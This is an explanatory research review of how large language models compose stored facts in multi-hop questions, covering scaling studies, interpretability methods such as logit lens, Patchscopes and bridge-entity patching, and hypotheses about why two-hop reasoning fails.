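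The rankings from the playground's small models largely held. Canon layers, the component that improved the transformers, pass information directly between neighboring tokens. With these layers, GLA, the simplest linear design, matched Gated DeltaNet on standard benchmarks and beat Mamba2. Playground results had also indicated that linear models are worse at retrieving information from a prompt. With 2,000 tokens of unrelated text in the prompt, the best linear model with 8 billion parameters recalled a stated birth year 68% of the time, compared with more than 97% for transformers of that size.

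None of these results concerns composition. In the playground, transformers outperformed linear models on multi-hop questions, following chains two to four times as long. But Allen-Zhu couldn't confirm this at larger scale, because almost every model was guessing on two-hop questions. His large runs therefore don't show whether the results of small experiments on multi-hop questions carry over.

On these questions, which were about people born in the same year, only the 8-billion-parameter transformers clearly beat the 33.3% expected from guessing among three years. The extra hop was the problem, because every model recalled directly stated years at least 99% of the time. Adding three worked examples to the prompt made no noticeable difference, and neither did other wordings or hybrid models that combine attention with linear layers.

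The largest transformers scored about 50%, but they may have answered fewer than half the questions by composing facts. A model that worked out the answer 25% of the time and guessed among the three years the rest of the time would score 25% + 75%/3 = 50%. So would a model that only ruled out one wrong year and guessed between the other two.

Allen-Zhu's test put all the facts in the prompt, so it doesn't measure how well models combine facts stored in their parameters. Greenblatt's tests of Claude Opus 4.5 with tables of facts showed that these two abilities can differ greatly in the same model. Storage in the wrong layers can't explain the failures in Allen-Zhu's test, since the models didn't have to recall anything from training. They had apparently not yet learned to use one retrieved fact to look up another.

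Allen-Zhu expects latent three-hop reasoning to need even larger training runs. This agrees with the depth prediction, but it is a guess. An 8-billion-parameter run, the largest he did, already costs roughly $100,000.

### Do larger models compose better?

The small-model studies disagree about the effect of size. In the 2024 experiments by Wang, Yue and colleagues, larger models learned composition in fewer steps, but the pattern of successes and failures stayed the same at every φ they tested. Yao and colleagues trained models with up to about 770 million parameters on their smaller dataset. Like the 124-million-parameter model, these needed 5 times as much training data for three hops as for two, and 20 times as much for four. The largest model has three times as many layers as the 124-million-parameter one, so extra depth beyond the minimum did not reduce the need for data.

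Karmim and colleagues write that scaling can make composition worse because larger models favor memorized shortcuts. They cite *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning* (2025), which then had a different title. In that study, Wang, Tan and colleagues trained models with 0.3 million to 1.3 billion parameters on networks of facts and tested them on missing facts that followed from the others. For example, if A is B's father and B is C's father, then A is C's grandfather. This is harder than an ordinary two-hop question because "grandfather" doesn't specify which two relations to chain, so the model has to learn the rule from examples.

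One network, from the public database Freebase, had 310,116 facts about 14,505 entities. After long training, the loss on the missing facts fell and then rose as model size increased. The loss on the training facts kept falling with size, so the largest models were memorizing more and generalizing less.

The current version of the paper makes a more limited claim than Karmim and colleagues' summary suggests. Its main finding is that extra parameters bring no benefit beyond a certain size. Larger models can match the best result if training stops at the right time, and they get worse only if it continues too long.

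The training settings may explain why this study found that extra size hurt and the others did not. Wang, Tan and colleagues used no weight decay. Their synthetic networks also had at most 0.9 deducible facts per atomic fact, compared with at least 5.4 in the tests of model size by Wang, Yue and colleagues. Most of the synthetic runs made about 100 passes through the data, while the transformer in the 2024 study needed more than 1,000 to generalize fully. These settings may have done little to discourage the larger models from memorizing, and some runs may have ended before a late improvement.

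Wang, Tan and colleagues also looked for what determines the best size. They measured the complexity of a network of facts by how unpredictable a random walk through it is:

*H* = *N* × (log λ + *H*ᵣ).

Here *N* is the number of entities, log λ reflects how many entities the walk could move to at each step, and *H*ᵣ is the uncertainty about which relation it will follow. Across the synthetic networks, the best model size grew by about 124 parameters for each extra bit of *H*. The rule also came close to the best model size for the Freebase network.

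That is 0.008 bits per parameter, whereas earlier work found that models can memorize about 2 bits per parameter. The two figures measure different things, so the 250-fold gap is only a rough comparison, but it suggests that reasoning over facts takes far more capacity than storing them. Every synthetic network mixed rules of two to four steps, so the study can't show how much extra size each hop requires. Its authors caution that the results do not apply directly to models pretrained on large amounts of text.

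Larger size is unlikely to hurt in ordinary pretraining, because the harm came from repeating the same facts many times, and large models train on most of their text only about once. In the available results for large models, the larger ones did better. Allen-Zhu's transformers beat chance only at 8 billion parameters, though the smaller ones trained on as many tokens. In Wen and colleagues' tests, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo3 generalized more often than the 7-billion-parameter version.

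Neither comparison separates the effect of depth from that of size. Allen-Zhu's transformers get both deeper and wider as they grow, with 24, 26 and 32 layers at the three sizes. The 8-billion-parameter models could have done better because they had more layers or because each layer had more capacity. Training a deep, narrow model and a shallow, wide one with the same number of parameters on the same text would distinguish between these explanations, but both models would have to be large enough to do better than guessing on two-hop questions.

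## Do large models use the same internal steps as small ones?

Like small transformers, large models often answer two-hop questions in two steps. They first find the bridge entity, then use it to look up the answer. The best evidence is that when researchers replaced the bridge entity inside a model, the answer changed to match. But a large model may also use a shortcut, even on the same question, and it is less clear that models work through longer chains in the order of their layers. Researchers also disagree about why models fail when they know both facts.

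### Reading a hidden state and changing it

If large models work like Wang and colleagues' small transformer, the bridge entity should appear in lower layers than the answer. Researchers look for the bridge entity in a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that represent each token at each layer. A model normally converts only its final hidden state into probabilities for the next token, but a tool called the logit lens applies the same conversion to hidden states from earlier layers. If "Stevie" gets a high probability at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'", the model has probably found the bridge entity. The tool is unreliable in the lowest layers, where the model may represent the same information in a different form.

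Another method, patching, replaces a hidden state with one from elsewhere, such as another prompt, to see whether the answer changes. This is a stronger test than reading the bridge entity from a hidden state, because the model may not use an entity that can be read there, as in Ye and colleagues' small transformer before it learned to compose.

### Signs of each hop in Llama 2

Yang and colleagues (2024) looked for each hop separately in Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. For the first hop, they compared prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" with the same prompt about "Thriller", which has a different singer. They used the logit lens at the end of the song title to check whether "Superstition" made Stevie Wonder's name more probable. In the best layer, the expected increase occurred in 71% of prompts for the smallest model and 78% for the largest,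 compared with about 50% by chance.

To test the second hop, they nudged the hidden state in the direction that made Stevie Wonder's name more probable and checked whether the model's predictions moved closer to those it gave for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". This happened in 64% of cases for the smallest model and 61% for the largest, again compared with 50% by chance. Unlike the first hop, the second did not become clearer in larger models.

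Both tests succeeded in up to 46% of cases for the smallest model. Yang and colleagues compare this with a chance level of 25%, which assumes that each test succeeds half the time. If the tests were unrelated but succeeded at their actual rates of 71% and 64%, both would succeed in about 45% of cases. This comparison is rough because the best layers for the two tests differ, but it means that the 46% is little evidence that the hops work together.

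The averages combine kinds of question with very different results. The 70-billion-parameter model passed both tests more than 64% of the time on 12 of the 52 kinds. These 12, which include questions about the national anthem of the country led by a particular president, are better candidates for real two-step composition.

The caution from small models applies most to the first-hop result. In the smallest model, the 71% came from the last layer, which is too late for the model to use the bridge entity in another lookup. The second-hop test is better evidence because it changes the hidden state and measures the effect, but the effect is modest.

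### Where the bridge entity appears

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) examined the order of the hops more directly. They built 82,020 two-hop questions and tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. To remove shortcuts, they dropped questions that a model could still answer when part of the first hop was missing. For example, they excluded "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" if the model also gave Yoko Ono for "The spouse of Imagine is".

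They read hidden states with Patchscopes, which inserts a hidden state into a different prompt. That prompt lists names with short descriptions, so the model continues the list with a name and description for whatever the inserted state represents. Patchscopes can find entities in lower layers, where the logit lens often misses them.

The table shows the average layer where the researchers could first read the bridge entity at the end of the first hop (the word "Imagine"), and the average layer where they could first read the answer at the end of the question. The last column is about a repair described below.

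| Model | Number of layers | Bridge entity, when the model answered correctly | Bridge entity, when it failed | Answer, when it answered correctly | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 16.2 | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 16.9 | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 30.7 | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 14.1 | 66% |
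| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 13.5 | 63% |

In every model, the bridge entity appeared before the answer on average, which matches the layer-order prediction. Biran and colleagues also blocked the end of the question from receiving information from the end of the first hop. Together with their other measurements, this showed relevant information moving between the two points in 78–97% of the correctly answered questions, mostly in the middle layers. The blocking experiment is more convincing than the readings because it tests what the model's answer depends on.

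Whether the bridge entity can be read from a model does not predict well whether the model answers correctly. In Llama 3 8B, it could be read in 46% of the questions the model answered correctly and 46% of those it failed. In Pythia 6.9B, the figures were 75% and 78%. Ye and colleagues found the same problem in small transformers.

Biran and colleagues propose that models often fail because they find the bridge entity too late, after the layers that hold the second fact. They tested this by back-patching, which takes a hidden state from a later layer, puts it into an earlier one at the same token, and lets the model continue. This gives the model another chance to use the facts in its lower layers. Back-patching corrected between 32% and 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the token they chose.

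A failure counted as repaired if any pair of layers produced the right answer. A 32-layer model has 496 possible pairs, so some repairs could be due to chance. It would help to know how often trying the same number of unrelated changes would produce the right answer.

The timing also only partly fits their explanation. In four of the six models, the bridge entity appeared later in failures than in successes, though by only 0.2 layers in Llama 2 7B. In Pythia 6.9B, which had the highest repair rate, it appeared earlier in failures. Back-patching may therefore work for another reason. For example, the upper layers may lack the second fact even when the bridge entity appears early enough.

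### Replacing the bridge entity

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller account of Anthropic's experiment on the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers built a more interpretable approximation of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The approximation has 30 million components, called features, which often correspond to recognizable concepts. The researchers used it to trace which features led to the answer "Austin", then tested the result on the original model.

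Suppressing the features for Dallas weakened the features for Texas but hardly changed those for naming a capital. The model then named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for "capital" left the Texas features active, but the model no longer named a capital. The model therefore represents the state and the request for a capital separately, then combines them.

The same analysis found a shortcut alongside the two-step route. Both contributed to the answer, so classifying this question as either composed or memorized would be wrong. A test score can't show how much each route contributed, and suppressing one route may have little effect if the other is strong enough.

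The Dallas prompt is only one example, and Lindsey and colleagues chose their examples from cases where their method worked. They report that it gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their experiment shows that a large model can use the two-step route, but not how often it does.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on that question. It uses a refined version of the logit lens that corrects for changes in how a model represents information from layer to layer. When Claude was asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, this lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. Replacing the internal representation of "spider" with that of "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6.

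They repeated this on 50 two-hop questions, replacing each bridge entity with a random one of the same kind. The model's top answer changed to match the new bridge entity in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

In Sonnet 4.5, replacing the bridge entity took effect about 17% earlier than replacing the answer, as we would expect if the model finds the bridge entity and then uses it. The representation of "spider" might instead already contain some of the answer "8", but then both replacements should take effect at the same depth. This result is the clearest support for the layer-order prediction in a large model. The caution about readable but unused entities doesn't apply here, because the answers changed to match the replacement.

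In the remaining cases, the model may have used a shortcut, or the replacement may have missed part of the bridge entity's representation. The tool works best for single-token concepts, so it would miss many names.

### Do longer chains follow the same order?

*Layer-Order Inversion* argues that the two-step account does not extend to longer chains. It used Patchscopes on GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B, with questions of two to four hops. The table gives the average layer where each entity first became readable, counting only cases where the model correctly answered the full question and all its single-fact questions. The first bridge entity was read at the end of the starting entity's name, and the answer at the end of the question.

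| Hops | Llama 3 8B, first bridge entity | Llama 3 8B, answer | GPT-J-6B, first bridge entity | GPT-J-6B, answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.61 | 10.11 | 4.35 | 8.38 |
| 3 | 4.08 | 4.64 | 3.60 | 5.05 |
| 4 | 5.61 | 4.24 | 5.37 | 9.47 |

Both models followed the expected order on two-hop questions. On three-hop questions, Llama 3 8B's final answer became readable before the second bridge entity, which first became readable at layer 7.41. On four-hop questions, the answer became readable before even the first bridge entity. A model that strictly follows the chain could not reach the answer before the entities it depends on.

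On four-hop questions, GPT-J's answer still came about four layers after the first bridge entity, so it did not show the same reversal. But GPT-J answered only 42 of these questions correctly, which makes its averages less reliable.

The paper proposes that the lower layers recall many facts that might be relevant, including some from the end of the chain, and that attention in the upper layers then selects the answer. On this account, the model doesn't follow strict steps, and the ordinary two-step pattern is just the most likely path. The paper compares an early answer to an intuition, which may influence the model's choice even though the model didn't reach it by working through the chain.

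The test questions may explain part of the reversal. Llama 3 8B correctly answered 275 of the 672 four-hop questions for which it knew every fact, or 41%. That matches its rate on three-hop questions and is surprisingly high for such a small model, given that Gemini 3 Pro scored near chance on Greenblatt's four-hop questions. Many of the questions therefore probably allow shortcuts or good guesses. If a question asks for a continent, for example, the model can consider the few possible answers before it has followed any of the chain, so an early answer would be unsurprising.

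The early answer also seems to have little effect in Llama 3 8B, the model with the clearest reversal. To measure this, the researchers added noise to the starting entity's name, then copied the resulting hidden states one at a time into an ordinary run. In GPT-J, disrupting the lower layers near the end of the question reduced the probability of the right answer more than disrupting them at the starting entity. In Llama 3 8B, disrupting them near the end of the question had much less effect than disrupting them at the starting entity.

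So the answer may be readable early in Llama 3 8B without the model relying on it. Ye and colleagues found the same gap between what is readable and what the model uses for bridge entities. *Layer-Order Inversion* is good evidence that the order in which entities become readable is not a reliable guide to how a model answers long questions, but weaker evidence that the model completes the hops out of order. Repeating the replacement experiments of Gurnee and colleagues on three-hop and four-hop questions without shortcuts would be a better test.

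A large model can work through dependent steps of arithmetic layer by layer. When Opus 4.5 had to work out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Gurnee and colleagues found that 21, 42 and 49 ranked first in their readings at successively later layers, and they confirmed the order by patching. These steps involve calculation rather than stored facts, so the result does not show that large models work through long chains of facts the same way.

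### Computation across filler

Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, examined the internals of two much larger open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, as the models processed filler such as rows of dots. Filler raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 54% to about 72% on problems that add a given number to a recalled one, such as Mozart's age at death, and from 31% to 61% on systems of equations. Filler placed before the question did not help, which makes sense because the model can't work on a question it hasn't read.

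With filler present, the end of the prompt attended much less to the question and more to the filler. The filler tokens attended to the question and to each other. When DeepSeek had to add two recalled numbers, the logit lens usually showed the first number in the early filler tokens and the second in later ones. The sum appeared in the top layers just before the answer.

To test whether the model used this information, Brauer and colleagues copied what it had stored at the filler tokens in one question into another. For questions that involved one recalled number, the first question's answer rose from about 96th place among the model's predictions to 11th, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. The information stored at the filler tokens therefore affects the model's answer, but the model also gets information from elsewhere.

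The systems of equations are closer to a chain of hops, because each value depends on the one before. Without filler, the intermediate values appeared in order through the layers at the end of the prompt. With filler, they appeared in the same order of layers but were spread across the filler tokens. This suggests that the model's usual process follows the layers and that filler gives the model more places to carry it out. Brauer and colleagues compared average patterns in one task, so their results do not establish that the process is identical with and without filler.

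One of their tasks does have a bridge entity, because it asks for a letter in the name of a state's capital or of a chemical element. When DeepSeek answered correctly, the city or element was among the top two words they decoded from the filler 67% of the time. The second step is to find a letter in the name, so this task doesn't show whether filler helps a model look up a second stored fact.

### Why do models fail when they know both facts?

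Researchers have proposed several explanations. Wang and colleagues propose that the upper layers lack a usable copy of the second fact. Balesni and colleagues suggest that the model represents the bridge entity in a form that lets it produce the entity's name but not look up another fact about it. Biran and colleagues propose that the model finds the bridge entity too late to look up the second fact.

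In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough: Understanding Two-Hop Generalization in Language Models*, Zhang and colleagues add detail to the explanation about missing facts. However, they tested only small transformers trained from scratch, even in their experiments with a Llama-style design and natural-language text. Their results therefore suggest a hypothesis about large pretrained models but are not evidence for it.

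Zhang and colleagues argue that the upper layers learn only to pass on the answer to an isolated fact, not to use the fact as a second hop. To test this, they gave only the upper layers extra training, presenting the isolated facts as hidden states instead of ordinary symbols and including no two-hop questions. The model became much better at using those facts as second hops, which supports their explanation.

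They also found evidence for the explanation about the bridge entity's form. They compared the hidden state for a bridge entity in the fifth layer with the state for the same entity in the first layer when the prompt named it directly. In an ordinary transformer, the similarity was about 0, where 1 means the two states point in the same direction. When the upper and lower layers shared parameters, the similarity rose to 0.81 and the model could use most isolated facts as second hops. But sharing parameters also gives the upper layers access to every fact in the lower ones, so this experiment can't separate the two explanations.

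The evidence from pretrained models is similarly mixed. Feng and colleagues' OLMo model did best with invented second-hop facts when only its last eight layers could change, which supports the idea that these facts must be in the upper layers. The success of back-patching also fits this idea, because back-patching lets the model use facts in lower layers. But it would be unlikely to work if the lower layers could not use the bridge entity's later form at all, which suggests that this form is not always the obstacle for natural facts. It may still be the obstacle for invented people, such as Balesni and colleagues' couples.

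Gurnee and colleagues found that models can often recall a single fact without relying on the word-like representations that carry the bridge entity in two-hop questions. This fits Zhang and colleagues' view that recalling a fact directly and using it as a second hop are different processes.

Other failures don't fit any of these explanations well. *Layer-Order Inversion* found that when a model failed, facts from later in the chain were often less readable in the lower layers, even though the model could recall each one when asked directly. In other cases, the upper layers did not favor the right answer strongly enough over the bridge entities. When DeepSeek V3 got a sum wrong, Brauer and colleagues could usually read both recalled numbers but not their total, so the model had apparently recalled both facts but failed to combine them. Adding is different from looking up a second fact, but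 a multi-hop question could fail at a similar point.

Behavior could help distinguish the three main explanations, because each predicts that different questions will fail together.

| Explanation | Questions that should tend to fail together |
|---|---|
| The upper layers lack the second fact | Questions with the same second fact, even if they reach it through different first facts |
| The bridge entity has the wrong form for a lookup | Questions with the same bridge entity, even if both facts differ |
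| The model finds the bridge entity too late | Questions with the same first fact, even if they ask for different second facts |

Suppose a model can name the performer of "Imagine" but not the performer's spouse. If it can give the performer's birthplace, it has identified John Lennon early enough for at least one lookup. If it also can't name the spouse of the person who wrote *In His Own Write*, another description of Lennon, the problem probably lies with the fact about his spouse. These patterns would not be fully reliable, since some facts are in lower layers than others and the model could identify Lennon in time to look up one fact but not another.

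Biran and colleagues' questions would be a good starting point because they are public and involve bridge entities with many recorded facts. Researchers could first sort a model's failures by first fact, bridge entity and second fact, then use patching on each group. If the model fails to use a second fact after every first hop, they could take its representation of the bridge entity from a prompt that names the entity and insert it at different layers. If the model succeeds only when they insert it into the lower layers, the upper layers probably lack the fact. If it also succeeds when they insert it at the layer where the model normally finds the bridge entity, the fact was available and the original representation was the problem.
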